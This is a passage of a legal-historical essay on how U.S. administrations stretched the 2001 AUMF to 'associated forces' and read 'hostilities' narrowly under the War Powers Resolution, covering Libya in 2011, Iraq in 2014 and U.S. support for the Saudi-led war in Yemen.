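In *Hamlily v. Obama* (2009), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed with the new Obama administration that "associated forces" meant co-belligerents, and cited Bradley and Goldsmith. He added that sharing al Qaeda's philosophy, or even a common purpose, was not enough without an actual association in the current conflict. The administration also claimed power to detain people who "substantially supported" these groups without belonging to them. Bates pressed its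 lawyers for a basis for this in the law of war, found they had none, and rejected the claim.

The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled more favorably for the government in *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010). It upheld the detention of Ghaleb Al-Bihani, a Yemeni who had cooked for the 55th Arab Brigade, a unit that fought for the Taliban and had al Qaeda members in its command structure. The judges noted that Congress had used the phrase "associated forces" in a 2006 law on military trials. They accepted support as a ground for detention, and two of the three also said that the international law of war did not limit the president's powers under the AUMF.

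That last step would have been a strange one to build on, because the idea of co-belligerency, which brought new groups under the AUMF, came from the law of war, and the panel was prepared to drop that law's limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Activity Concerning Enemy Combatant Detainees* records that a majority of the court's active judges later described the passage as non-binding. The Obama administration did not use the broader authority the passage offered, and continued to argue that the law of war shaped its authority.

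These cases involved narrow facts, though defenders often cite them as judicial approval of the whole theory. Al-Bihani's brigade already existed on September 11 and surrendered in Afghanistan within months. The court even found that the brigade fitted the AUMF's original words, because it had helped to harbor al Qaeda by defending the Taliban. That ruling gives little support for bombing a group that formed years later in another country.

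### Congress repeats the phrase, and Johnson defines it

In section 1021 of the defense authorization act for 2012, Congress affirmed that the AUMF allowed the military to detain anyone who was part of or "substantially supported" al Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces fighting the United States or its coalition partners. This nearly repeated the administration's definition, including the element that Bates had rejected. Legislators argued over whether they were confirming an existing power or enlarging it, a dispute that *The National Defense Authorization Act for FY2012* (Elsea and Garcia, 2012) describes as central to the debate. The section states that it is not meant to "limit or expand" the president's authority or the scope of the AUMF. Congress therefore adopted the phrase "associated forces" without defining it, naming any such group, or explicitly extending it from detention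 to killing.

Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a definition in February 2012, in a lecture that Wittes (2012) published as *Jeh Johnson Speech at Yale Law School*. An associated force had to be:

1. an armed group with some organization that had "entered the fight alongside al Qaeda", and
2. a co-belligerent of al Qaeda, meaning that the group was itself fighting the United States or one of its coalition partners.

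Johnson said "associated force" was not an open-ended concept, and that a group did not qualify just because it embraced al Qaeda's ideology. He also said the AUMF had no geographic limit, and that courts were not suited to reviewing decisions about whom to target.

In *Johnson Remarks Spur More Questions Than Answers*, the advocacy group Human Rights First welcomed Johnson's statement that the war had limits but called its extension to vaguely defined associated forces "much too amorphous". The complaint has some force, because "entered the fight" could mean a joint attack, a shipment of weapons or a pledge of loyalty. Because the second condition includes coalition partners, a group could also qualify by fighting an American ally in its own country without attacking Americans.

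Still, the test ruled out most of the world's terrorist groups, and a government lawyer had stated it publicly two years before its hardest case. The weakness was that the executive branch wrote the test, gathered the intelligence and decided which groups met it. A prisoner could make the government defend its evidence before a judge, as Parhat had, but a group on a target list had no comparable hearing.

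### The classified list and al-Shabaab

For some time the public knew the test but not which groups had met it. Goldsmith (2013) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that legal innovations had supported a "mostly officially secret" geographical expansion of the war on terrorism, though he considered the interpretations legitimate. That summer the news organization ProPublica reported that the Pentagon was keeping its list of associated forces classified. Members of Congress could get briefings, but voters could not learn which groups the president had chosen to fight under the law.

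Stephen Preston, Johnson's successor, told a Senate hearing in May 2014 which groups American forces were fighting under the AUMF. He updated the list in an April 2015 Department of Defense speech, *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force*. The updated list included al Qaeda, the Taliban and certain other groups in Afghanistan; al Qaeda's branch in Yemen; the Nusra Front and the al Qaeda members called the Khorasan Group in Syria; and the Islamic State. In Somalia and Libya, it covered only "individuals who are part of al-Qa'ida".

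The wording for Somalia mattered because of al-Shabaab, an insurgent group that emerged there in the mid-2000s and pledged allegiance to al Qaeda in 2012. Preston's list covered an al-Shabaab fighter only if he also belonged to al Qaeda. In December 2016, a White House report on its legal framework for using force listed al-Shabaab itself as covered. Any of the group's thousands of fighters could now be a target without a personal tie to al Qaeda. The administration made the change without a vote in Congress.

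Al-Shabaab fit Johnson's test better than some critics allow, since it was an organized, armed group that had publicly joined al Qaeda. But it could not have aided the September 11 attacks, and most of its fighting was over control of Somalia. In 2001 Congress turned down a White House draft broad enough to cover a Somali insurgency, which suggests that legislators did not want the law to reach that far.

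### The Islamic State

The Islamic State seemed unlikely to qualify as an associated force, since that term means a group that fights alongside al Qaeda. It had once been al Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al Qaeda's leaders publicly disowned it in February 2014 after a power struggle. At the time, it was fighting the Nusra Front, al Qaeda's branch in Syria.

President Obama began bombing the Islamic State in Iraq on August 8, 2014. Just Security notes that the administration sent Congress several separate reports early in the campaign. In September, about a month into the bombing and before 60 days had passed, the administration said that the 2001 AUMF authorized the fight.

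Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant who had known Osama bin Laden before the attacks, led a group that began bombing targets in Iraq in 2003. In 2004 he pledged allegiance to bin Laden, who endorsed him as al Qaeda's leader in Iraq. American troops fought the group, at times almost daily, until they left Iraq in 2011. In the 2015 speech, Preston concluded from this history that the AUMF had covered the group "since at least 2004" and still did, even though it had changed its name and quarreled with al Qaeda.

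Preston's best argument was that if a split could end a group's coverage, the enemy, rather than Congress and the president, would "control the scope of the AUMF by splintering into rival factions". Preston conceded that the case would look different if the group had appeared from nowhere in 2014, or had at some point renounced violence against the United States. Preston answered "zero" when asked how many new groups this reading had added.

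That answer is right only if the Islamic State of 2014 was the same group it had been in 2004, which is the point in dispute. Its leadership showed continuity and it was still hostile to the United States, but by 2014 it also governed territory and had recruited many fighters who had never served al Qaeda. Under the argument about splits, a group that pledges loyalty to al Qaeda comes under the AUMF and stays under it even after breaking with al Qaeda. As a result, the AUMF covered both the Islamic State and the Nusra Front while they were at war with each other.

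Another problem with dating the coverage to 2004 is that Preston's speech cites no public determination from that time. The military did not need one, because it was fighting al-Zarqawi's group under a separate authorization that Congress had passed in 2002 for the war in Iraq. Preston used the 2002 law as a second basis for fighting the Islamic State, arguing that it had always covered terrorist threats arising from Iraq. Few people outside government can have known before 2014 that al-Zarqawi's 2004 pledge to bin Laden would matter so much.

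### Where the chain could have stopped

The table follows al-Zarqawi's group through the government's reasoning. The last column suggests rules that would have interrupted it.

| Event | Legal step | Rule that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001: al Qaeda attacks the United States | The AUMF covers the organization responsible | None needed |
| 2003: al-Zarqawi's group attacks in Iraq | None; Preston does not claim that the 2001 law covered the group yet | None needed |
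| 2004: al-Zarqawi pledges loyalty to bin Laden | A group that joins al Qaeda's fight comes under the law | A list of enemies that only Congress can lengthen |
| 2014: al Qaeda disowns the group | Coverage survives the break | An expiry date, or an end to coverage when the alliance ends |

In 2004, a group that had no part in the September 11 attacks came under the 2001 authorization, on the theory that joining al Qaeda was enough. The theory did not attract wide notice until a decade later. Most of the public argument in 2014 was about whether the Islamic State had left al Qaeda, which matters only to someone who accepts that joining was enough.

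A closed list of groups would have forced Congress to vote in 2004 on adding al-Zarqawi's group, al Qaeda in Iraq. The vote probably would not have changed the war, because the group was killing American soldiers and Congress would very likely have added it within days. But it would have left a record of what Congress thought it was approving, which would have been useful later.

An expiry date would have mattered more in 2014. In February 2015 Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against the Islamic State "or associated persons or forces", but Congress never passed it, partly because members disagreed about limits on ground troops and on duration. The deadlock had little effect on the administration, which claimed it already had authority. If the 2001 law had lapsed after ten years, the bombing would have been subject to the 60-day clock during that deadlock, unless the 2002 Iraq law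 covered it.

Better review of evidence helped Parhat, but it would have made little difference here because al-Zarqawi and bin Laden announced their alliance publicly. No court needed secret reports to confirm it. Such review works best against doubtful claims about obscure groups.

### How far Congress and the courts went along

Defenders of the extension have a stronger case than the text of the AUMF alone suggests. Congress paid for these campaigns year after year, and in 2011 it wrote the executive's detention standard into law. In a December 2013 opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh, the D.C. Circuit stated as fact that the country was fighting an "ongoing war against al Qaeda, the Taliban, and associated forces". Robert Chesney's *Beyond the Battlefield, Beyond Al Qaeda* found a "remarkable degree of cross-branch and cross-party consensus" on detention and lethal force by the end of the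 first decade after the attacks.

Chesney also predicted that this stability was "certain to collapse" in the second decade, as the undisputed war in Afghanistan wound down. Circumstances changed as he expected, but the executive extended the legal framework to al-Shabaab and the Islamic State, and it remained in place after the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. An Army captain's lawsuit over the campaign against the Islamic State, *Smith v. Obama*, ended without a ruling on whether the AUMF covered that group.

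The kind of fighting probably made the authorization easier to extend. Goldsmith and Waxman (2016) link the Obama administration's legal innovations to its reliance on drones, cyber operations and special forces rather than the large deployments of the Bush years. Small operations put fewer American soldiers at risk, so members of Congress had less reason to demand a vote.

Goldsmith accepted the legal steps but objected to where they led. He helped devise the co-belligerency theory and in 2013 still thought the readings legitimate, but in 2021 he told the House that Congress had "lost significant control" of its war powers. Goldsmith (2021), in *Written Statement of Jack Goldsmith*, urged Congress to reclaim that control by reforming the authorizations passed after September 11. The critics' textual objection remains good, because the phrase "associated forces" is not in the AUMF and a later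 law on detention is an indirect way to authorize a war.

### Counting the uses

Counts of where the AUMF has been used differ mainly because they measure different things. A Congressional Research Service memorandum of February 2018 found 41 public records, involving 19 countries, in which a president cited the AUMF for military or related action. The records included deployments, detentions and military trials, so 41 is not a count of wars or strikes, and it excludes anything the government kept classified.

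In a broader study published in December 2021, Stephanie Savell, an anthropologist with the Costs of War project at Brown University, found that administrations had cited the AUMF for operations in 22 countries. The operations included air strikes, ground combat, detention and support for foreign armies. Their number was unknown because reports to Congress often described them only in general terms.

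Savell also counted 85 countries in which the United States conducted some counterterrorism activity from 2018 to 2020, and 78 from 2021 to 2023. These counts include training programs and exercises that need no authorization to use force, although people sometimes quote them as the reach of the AUMF. The figure of 22 is the fairer measure of that reach, and it is still high for a law whose drafters were thinking mainly of Afghanistan.

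### The law in 2025 and 2026

The AUMF is still in force. The federal government's December 2025 compilation of the U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* has the same operative sentence that Bush signed. That month Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war with Iraq, including the one Preston had used as a second basis for fighting the Islamic State, but not the 2001 law. American aircraft also struck Islamic State targets in Syria that month. The executive branch needed no new legal theory for the strikes because it had counted the group as covered by the 2001 law for 11 years.

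According to Just Security, the Trump administration defended continuing its strikes on alleged drug boats and its war on Iran past 60 days by arguing about "hostilities". It would not have needed that argument if the AUMF had covered those operations. The required link to September 11 still excludes some enemies, even after 25 years of broad reading.

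## 2011: The Obama administration says the Libya bombing is not "hostilities"

President Obama could not use the 2001 AUMF to justify the air war he joined in Libya in March 2011, because Muammar Qadhafi's government had no part in the September 11 attacks and the administration did not present it as an associated force. Congress passed no other authorization, and American drones were still firing on Libyan targets after the 60-day limit had passed. The administration accepted that Congress could set such a limit but argued that the operation was not the kind of "hostilities" the limit covered.

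### Seven months over Libya

An uprising against Qadhafi began in mid-February 2011, and his forces responded by shelling and bombing civilians. On March 17, as his forces prepared to retake the rebel city of Benghazi, Qadhafi promised to show "no mercy and no pity" to people who kept resisting. Later that day, the UN Security Council authorized member states to use "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of occupying the country. Obama met congressional leaders on March 18, and American and allied forces began strikes the next day. He reported to Congress on March 21, within the 48-hour limit, so the 60th day fell on May 20.

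American forces did the most at the start, when they destroyed air defenses so that allies could patrol a no-fly zone. NATO took command on March 31 and was running every part of the operation by April 4. In *United States Activities in Libya* (2011), a report to Congress dated June 15, the White House said that allies had flown three-quarters of the more than 10,000 sorties, or individual flights, since the handover, which leaves roughly 2,500 for the United States. It also said that the United States had supplied nearly 70 percent of the coalition's intelligence and most of its aerial refueling. Harold Koh, who had been the State Department's legal adviser, defends the operation in *The War Powers and Humanitarian Intervention* (2016) and writes that allies flew about 90 percent of the strike sorties.

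By June 3 the Pentagon had spent $715.9 million, more than half of it on munitions. It expected to have spent about $1.1 billion by the end of September, including about $52 million more on munitions, so it was planning for American forces to keep firing. Rebels captured Qadhafi on October 20, and he died in their custody. NATO ended the mission on October 31, more than five months after the 60th day.

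### The April opinion on "war"

Before the first strike, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that Obama could begin without Congress's approval. Caroline Krass, the office's acting head, set out the reasoning on April 1 in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011). She first asked whether the operation served important national interests, and found that it served two, stability in the region and the credibility of the Security Council. She then asked whether it would be a "war" in the constitutional sense, which might require Congress's approval in advance.

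Under OLC's test, whether the operation was a war depended on its "anticipated nature, scope, and duration". Normally only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" would count, typically with American personnel at significant risk for a substantial period. OLC had earlier used the same test to conclude that sending up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995 would not be war. The Libya plan had a narrow goal and involved no ground troops, and it looked modest compared with the two months of bombing in Yugoslavia in 1999.

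Lawyers apply the test to the operation the president plans, and the actual operation may grow beyond that plan. In a remark quoted by the Cato Institute, Goldsmith said it became harder to represent the mission as limited "as the days drag on". Krass had left regime change out of her analysis because Obama had said it was not a military objective. By late June Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, saw "an all but declared campaign to drive Qadhafi from power". He asked the administration what specific limits applied to the operation's duration. In his written answer, Koh repeated that the duration was limited but gave no date or number of days.

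OLC also used the War Powers Resolution to support its conclusion. It reasoned that a law requiring a report within 48 hours and withdrawal within 60 days "makes sense only if" presidents may start some fighting on their own. It also argued that by allowing 60 or 90 days, Congress had signaled that its approval mattered most for long wars like Vietnam. So in April the administration used the time limit to help justify starting without a vote, and in June it said the limit did not apply. Under the two arguments together, Obama never needed a vote.

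### How Obama chose a reading

By Koh's account, officials saw three options as the 60th day approached. They could end the operation, which most of them thought would let the killing resume. They could ask Congress for authorization, but around day 57 they heard that members did not want to vote on it. Or they could follow Senator John McCain's advice and declare the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional, which would have started a second fight in Washington.

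Koh looked for a fourth option, using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as his model. Government lawyers had helped devise a naval "quarantine" of Cuba, which many legal scholars attacked as a blockade under another name. Koh thinks the lawyers have been proved right, because the quarantine helped avoid both inaction and nuclear war. But the comparison also supports his critics, because in both cases the lawyers started with a policy the government wanted and looked for a legal category that would permit it.

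Krass and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, disagreed with Koh. JURIST's *Obama administration lawyers divided over legality of US operations in Libya* (2011), which summarizes a New York Times story by Charlie Savage, reports that both told Obama the operations were "hostilities". On that view, American forces had to leave by May 20 unless Congress authorized them to stay.

The disagreement was probably narrower than this suggests. Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, wrote that the advice was to end or scale back the operations. According to *Liveblogging Session 7*, Lawfare's summary of a later talk by Savage, Krass and Johnson thought the United States would not be in hostilities if it stopped firing missiles. Johnson had circulated a paper proposing that Americans only refuel allied planes and provide surveillance.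 The military disliked the idea because it thought withdrawing American weapons would make Qadhafi's forces more likely to shoot down a NATO aircraft, and would deprive NATO of armed drones it might need around chemical weapons depots.

So Obama could have stayed in the coalition past May 20 on his more cautious lawyers' reading, though this would have somewhat weakened the military campaign. Koh objects that the text and history of the War Powers Resolution give no basis for treating a few missile strikes as the difference between hostilities and no hostilities. He has a point, because a crew that refuels a bomber is also helping to bomb. But his objection could just as well mean that refueling counts as hostilities too. And if the law requires a line somewhere, "hostilities" more naturally describes firing missiles at another country's forces than passing fuel to an ally.

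Obama also settled the dispute in an unusual way. OLC normally collects the views of other agencies and then decides what the law means, and the attorney general or the president rarely overrules it. According to the Savage report quoted in emptywheel's *Obama Bypassed OLC on Bin Laden Killing*, Krass instead submitted her office's views less formally, alongside those of other lawyers, and Obama decided between them. He sided with Koh and Robert Bauer, the White House counsel. Attorney General Eric Holder said the Justice Department did not consider their reading the best interpretation of the statute, though he did not rule it out. Bauer later wrote to Koh that he had thought it "a reasonable, good faith interpretation" and had expected strong disagreement.

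That June, the law professor Bruce Ackerman attacked the decision in a New York Times column titled "Legal Acrobatics, Illegal War". Dawn Johnsen, who had led OLC under President Clinton, called the process "highly unusual" and argued that future presidents should not rely on the result. Koh answers that the president has the final say, that OLC has never been the only office to answer such questions, and that the 1975 letter on "hostilities" came from the State and Defense Departments. These points are correct, but OLC usually gives a president one answer, which he must openly overrule if he dislikes it. On Libya, Obama received several answers and could pick the one that let the strikes continue.

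Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, told Savage that the theory was "on the table before the decision", so officials did not invent it afterward to excuse a missed deadline. The administration first explained its reading publicly on June 15, 26 days after the deadline, in one paragraph on page 25 of a 32-page report to Congress.

### Koh's four factors

Koh (2011) presented the full argument on June 28 in *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that because "hostilities" had no fixed definition, its meaning depended on past practice and the facts of each operation. He then described four ways the American operation was limited. The table lists his evidence beside facts that weaken it.

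| Factor | Koh's evidence | Evidence on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | A supporting role in a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a UN mandate | The White House said that if the United States left, other countries would likely leave too |
| Exposure of US forces | No casualties, no ground troops and no active exchanges of fire | The Pentagon gave "danger pay" to crews flying over Libya |
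| Risk of escalation | Little chance of a large ground war or of fighting in more countries | NATO had just extended the mission by 90 days, and Obama wanted Qadhafi gone |
| Military means | Strikes only on air defenses and, by drone, on selected targets | American strikes increased in the weeks before the deadline |

Some of the evidence that the bombing was "hostilities" is weaker than it looks. Koh noted that the Pentagon gives similar danger pay in dozens of countries, including Greece and Jordan, where nobody thinks the United States is in hostilities. The strikes increased between about day 40 and day 55 because Qadhafi's forces had put laptops on jeeps and linked them to surviving anti-aircraft missiles, and only armed drones were accurate enough to destroy these mobile units. Even with the increase, Koh estimated that the United States had dropped less than 1 percent as many munitions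 since the handover as it had in Kosovo. He put the Kosovo figure at more than 23,000, which suggests a couple of hundred at most in Libya over that period.

The first factor, that US forces played a "supporting role," is the weakest. In the same report that used the phrase, the White House warned that the coalition could hardly operate without American help. If Congress wanted a say in whether the country fought Libya, it is odd for that say to depend on which country's pilots dropped most of the bombs.

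### What happens when one fact changes

Koh said the factors counted in combination. Had any been absent, or present to a different degree, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn". He did not say which changes would alter the conclusion, and he gave no weights or thresholds, so the only way to learn how the test works is to apply it to different facts.

If a Libyan missile had brought down an American plane and killed the crew, the second factor would have been weaker, but the conclusion would probably have been the same. Koh cited Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993 as cases in which earlier administrations had not applied the 60-day rule even though Americans were dying in combat. If Obama had sent a few thousand soldiers, exposure and the risk of escalation would have risen, and the argument would very likely have failed. It would also have failed if American crews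 had flown most of the strikes for months, as they did over Kosovo. Koh, who was also at the State Department then, recalls that few people in the government doubted that Kosovo involved hostilities.

The hardest case is the same strikes as in Libya, made by the United States alone and without a UN mandate. Only the first factor changes. Koh stressed how unusual the NATO mission was, so perhaps he would have called this hostilities. But a later lawyer could argue that the mission was still "limited" because the president had defined a narrow goal.

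This matters most for a long campaign of drone strikes. Nobody shoots back at a drone's pilot, who may be on another continent. The strikes can be small and infrequent, and the group under attack may have no way to escalate. Such a campaign easily satisfies three of the four factors, and it satisfies the first unless that factor requires allies and a humanitarian purpose. It could also go on for ten years without counting as "hostilities", because duration is not one of Koh's factors. That omission is strange, because OLC's test for "war" includes duration and the provision Koh was interpreting exists to set a time limit.

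Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers who testified the same day, argued that on the administration's reasoning, a country with far superior forces could crush another from the air without ever being in hostilities. Koh's fourth factor meets this objection for a bombing campaign on that scale, which would not use limited means, but not for small strikes that continue indefinitely.

Lugar asked whether the administration was avoiding the word "hostilities" to protect its drone strikes on al Qaeda. Koh replied that the 2001 AUMF already authorized those strikes. That is a good answer for al Qaeda, but the exemption would still help a president who wanted to use drones against an enemy the AUMF does not cover.

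### History and text

Much of Koh's argument relied on past practice, but he left out some of the evidence against his position. He cited Lebanon as a case in which the Reagan administration denied that there were hostilities, but did not mention that Congress then passed a law declaring that there were. He also said that the House committee's 1973 report gave "no clear direction" on what "hostilities" meant. The report gave the committee's definition, which covered even some confrontations in which no shots were fired. Koh could have argued, correctly, that a committee report does not bind the president, but he should not have told the Senate that it gave no clear guidance.

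In 2016 Koh added that even if American forces were in hostilities during the first two weeks, they no longer were by day 60. This is his best reading of the facts, and a rule that lets hostilities end makes some sense. But section 5(b) requires the president to end the *use of force* that called for the report, and OLC had described the Libya operation as a use of force in April. A president who bombs heavily for two weeks and lightly for six months has reduced the use of force without ending it. Koh's argument resembles the splitting of the Persian Gulf clashes into separate incidents, except that the strikes in Libya had not paused.

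Another textual objection rested on section 8(c), which defines the "introduction" of American forces to include assigning them to command or coordinate foreign forces that are in hostilities. French and British pilots were plainly in hostilities over Libya, and an American officer led NATO's command. Koh replied that section 8(c) applies to the reporting requirement, not the 60-day clock. Otherwise, he said, the law could force the recall of a single American soldier assigned to help a foreign army. The law professor Robert Chesney had thought the objection rather damaging to the administration, but in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011) he called the reply "pretty effective".

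### An "armed conflict" without "hostilities"

Chesney was less impressed by Koh's treatment of "armed conflict". The House committee had replaced that phrase with "hostilities", which it considered broader. If "hostilities" is broader, any armed conflict should also count as hostilities. Lugar therefore asked whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh said yes, "for purposes of international law", but called this "a distinct inquiry" from the one under the statute.

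The two bodies of law do have different purposes. The international rules on armed conflict protect civilians and prisoners, so they should apply early and widely, whichever side is winning. The War Powers Resolution divides the decision to use force between Congress and the president. Koh said that past practice under it had focused particularly on "the expected dangers that confront U.S. forces". A single bombing raid may warrant the protections of the international rules but not a vote in Congress.

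This answer is unsatisfying because the House committee compared "hostilities" and "armed conflict" directly. Koh responded that the committee had not made clear what either term meant. Chesney was "underwhelmed", because lawyers had long ago developed a substantial body of law on what "armed conflict" means. He thought even the limited American strikes qualified. He allowed that the administration could still argue that the House report should not control the meaning of the statute, but that is a different argument from the claim that the report is unclear.

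Lugar also asked whether the United States would regard someone as taking a direct part in hostilities if they gave the Taliban the kind of help Americans were giving NATO, such as refueling and intelligence. Koh did not say yes or no. He answered that it depended heavily on the facts, and that lawyers did not generally use this concept from the law of war to interpret the War Powers Resolution.

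### Congress objects but does not act

Many members of Congress accused Obama of breaking the law. On June 3 the House passed *H. Res. 292* (2011), which stated that the president "has not sought, and Congress has not provided, authorization" for the operation and demanded a report within 14 days on why he had not asked for it. The resolution could not end the operation, but it led to the June 15 report in which the administration finally explained itself. Later that month the House refused either to authorize the operation or to cut off its funding.

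At the June 28 hearing, Koh asked the Senate for an authorization, which he said would "show a united front" to Qadhafi. The Foreign Relations Committee approved one but added a finding that the operations were hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, rejecting Koh's argument that they were not. The authorization never became law. Some House members sued in *Kucinich v. Obama*, but a court dismissed the case because they lacked standing.

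Koh reads this record as acquiescence, noting that three House measures against the administration's position failed and that leaders of both parties publicly called the operation lawful. In his Senate testimony, he had quoted several of them, including House Speaker John Boehner, who said on June 1 that the administration had met the law's requirements. But within weeks, according to JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution*, Boehner wrote to Obama to warn that the operation would violate the law from June 19, the 90th day. Koh did not mention this warning in his testimony.

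Koh treats Congress's failure to pass anything as acquiescence, and so as evidence that the operation could continue. This reverses the clock's default, under which an operation must end unless Congress authorizes it. Koh asks how the Congress of 1973 could stop the Congress of 2011 from acquiescing if one Congress cannot bind the next. But a later Congress can change a statute only by passing another one, not through remarks by party leaders.

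Koh also points out that Congress kept funding the operation, but this is weaker evidence of consent than the spending law for Kosovo. The White House told Congress that it would not request extra money for Libya and would pay from existing defense funds, so members never had to vote for a Libya budget. They could have cut off the money only by passing a new law, which Obama could have vetoed.

The administration's strongest evidence that it had cooperated with Congress was the more than 10 hearings and 30 briefings it had taken part in by mid-June. Burgin (2014), in *Where's the Consultation*, doubts that these amounted to consultation. The House committee had written in 1973 that consulting meant asking members for advice while a decision was still pending. Obama met congressional leaders one day before the strikes, after the Security Council had voted. Burgin, who spoke with a dozen senior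 congressional aides, found that legislators argued about "hostilities" and the clock but paid little attention to whether Obama had consulted them.

### Koh's later defense

Scholars split over the reading, though not all addressed the same question. Glennon criticized the constitutional reasoning in OLC's April opinion, which came before any dispute about the clock. The constitutional scholars Akhil Amar and Richard Pildes supported the administration. Johnsen disagreed with Koh's conclusion but conceded that his testimony had made "a strong and appropriately narrow case". Koh is right to complain that Johnsen never offers her own test for hostilities, but a critic can identify a clear case without defining the whole category, and several months of missile strikes look like a fairly clear one.

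Laurence Tribe of Harvard said in the summer of 2011 that he disagreed "completely" with Koh's analysis. On October 20, the day Qadhafi died, he emailed Koh that in retrospect the view "may have been the wiser one". By then the operation had stayed small and appeared to have succeeded. But an operation's outcome is poor evidence of what a statute means, so Libya's later collapse into disorder does not prove Koh wrong either.

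Koh still thinks the reading saved tens of thousands of lives. He would limit the precedent to operations that closely resemble Libya, with several countries taking part, a humanitarian mission, little violence, few casualties and a small risk of escalation. Those limits come from a law review article published five years later and do not bind anyone in government. In 2025 the Trump administration reused the argument for its strikes on alleged drug boats.

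## 2012 to 2024: Drones, allies and brief strikes stay outside the definition

In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the Libya bombing was not "hostilities", partly because Libyan forces could do little harm to the Americans taking part. Many other modern ways of using force also put Americans at little risk. Between 2012 and 2024 American forces often fought from the air, through allies or in short exchanges, and three administrations continued such operations without accepting that the 60-day limit required them to stop.

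### Iraq, 2014: four reports in a month

Obama reported air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq four times in 2014, on August 8, August 17, September 1 and September 8. Each report covered a particular task, such as relieving the siege of Mount Sinjar or helping Iraqi troops recapture the Mosul Dam. Obama called these "a series of discrete military operations" in *Letter from the President* (White House, September 23, 2014).

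Goldsmith (2014), in *A New Tactic to Avoid War Powers Resolution Time Limits?*, had noticed the pattern three weeks earlier, counting three letters on Iraq in a month and six that summer. He thought Obama was trying to avoid the 60-day limit. That limit ended on October 7 if the strikes were one operation, but if the last reported task, around the Haditha Dam, was separate, it had until November 7. Another report could have extended the campaign again.

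The tasks were real, and some were humanitarian. Just Security calls the first separate reports a good-faith effort, but argues that the near-weekly reports of August and September described what was becoming a single campaign. That seems right, since the enemy and the country stayed the same. Air power also makes it easier to split a campaign into separate operations, because aircraft return to base after each raid and the raid looks finished, while soldiers on the ground remain in danger between fights.

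The administration dropped this approach before anyone had to rule on it. On September 23, day 46, Obama announced a "systematic campaign" of unknown length and cited the 2001 and 2002 authorizations. Goldsmith quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that the 60-day limit "does not apply here". *Report 20140808A*, the database entry for the first letter at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security, classifies the letter as a hostilities report with more than 60 days of sustained activity. It links the letter to follow-up reports through June 2024, almost ten years after Obama told Congress that the strikes would be "limited in their scope and duration".

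### Yemen, 2015 to 2019: an ally does the bombing

In March 2015 Saudi Arabia and its partners began bombing the Houthis, a rebel movement that had seized Yemen's capital. The United States refueled their aircraft in flight and supplied intelligence and military advice. The Pentagon said its tankers would stay outside Yemeni airspace, and its targeting advisers worked in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain.

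In February 2018, Senators Bernie Sanders, Mike Lee and Chris Murphy proposed a joint resolution to end this support. William Castle, the Pentagon's acting general counsel, objected in a letter quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolution Seeks to End U.S. Support for Saudi-led Coalition Military Operations* (2018). Relying on the 1975 definition, he argued that there were no hostilities because no American units were exchanging fire with the Houthis as part of the support.

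The senators relied on section 8(c), which critics had also cited against Koh in 2011. It defines "introduction" to include Americans who "participate in the movement of" foreign forces that are fighting. Castle answered that the Americans themselves had to enter hostilities, and that they were not taking part in moving coalition forces against the Houthis anyway. Just Security's *The Legality of U.S. Support for the Saudi-Led Campaign in Yemen* finds his first argument hard to reconcile with the text. The Senate had written in 1973 that the clause was meant to prevent a repeat of the advisers' role in Vietnam and Laos. His second argument is also doubtful, because refueling a bomber in flight lets it go farther. But the article warns that a literal reading could put the United States in violation whenever it helped a foreign army at war, and concludes that under traditional interpretations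 the support had not crossed the threshold.

Castle had a stronger case than Koh did in 2011, because Americans fired the missiles in Libya. Krass and Johnson, the lawyers who lost the argument over Libya, had also thought that a mission without American missile strikes would not be hostilities. That distinction would have restrained Obama in Libya, but it left the United States free to support a much longer air war in Yemen. By early 2019 the coalition had carried out 18,000 air strikes, a third of them on nonmilitary targets, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Directing the Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities* (2019).

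Outsiders also had trouble checking the Pentagon's facts. When Senate staff asked whether American intelligence went only to defensive Saudi strikes, officials replied that the arrangements were classified. Yet the same set of answers, the Department of Defense's *RFIs to Senate Staff* (2018), openly stated that American forces in Yemen were "currently engaged in hostilities" with al Qaeda's local branch and the Islamic State. The executive already counted both groups as covered by the 2001 AUMF, so calling that fighting "hostilities" did not start the War Powers Resolution's clock. The operations did differ, since Americans attacked those two groups directly. But the contrast supports the complaint in *Senators Respond to Pentagon’s Yemen War Letter* (2018), from Sen. Mike Lee's office, that administrations read authorizations as broadly as possible and "hostilities" as narrowly as possible.

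The Senate set the resolution aside in March 2018 by 55 to 44, then passed it in December, after the refueling had stopped. In 2019 both chambers passed a new version that defined "hostilities" to include in-flight refueling for the war in Yemen. The House committee rejected the executive's "exceedingly narrow definition", and one member told the House that Congress "is not subject to the definitions conjured up by the Defense Department", according to the Congressional Record (2019).

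Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, dissented. He argued that the Resolution's fast procedures were only for American troops in live-fire hostilities, and that the new approach would let any member force a vote on security cooperation with more than 100 countries. The definition applied only to Yemen, which partly answers his objection, but the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2019) called the definition a "bad precedent".

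President Trump vetoed the resolution on April 16, 2019, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. According to Ma, it was the first time both chambers had passed a measure invoking the War Powers Resolution to limit a president's use of force. In his veto message, Trump justified helping the coalition fight the Houthis partly by citing the danger that Houthi missiles and drones posed to more than 80,000 Americans living in coalition countries. Under the executive's definition of "hostilities", however, danger to civilians does not count.

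### Militias and the Houthis, 2023 and 2024

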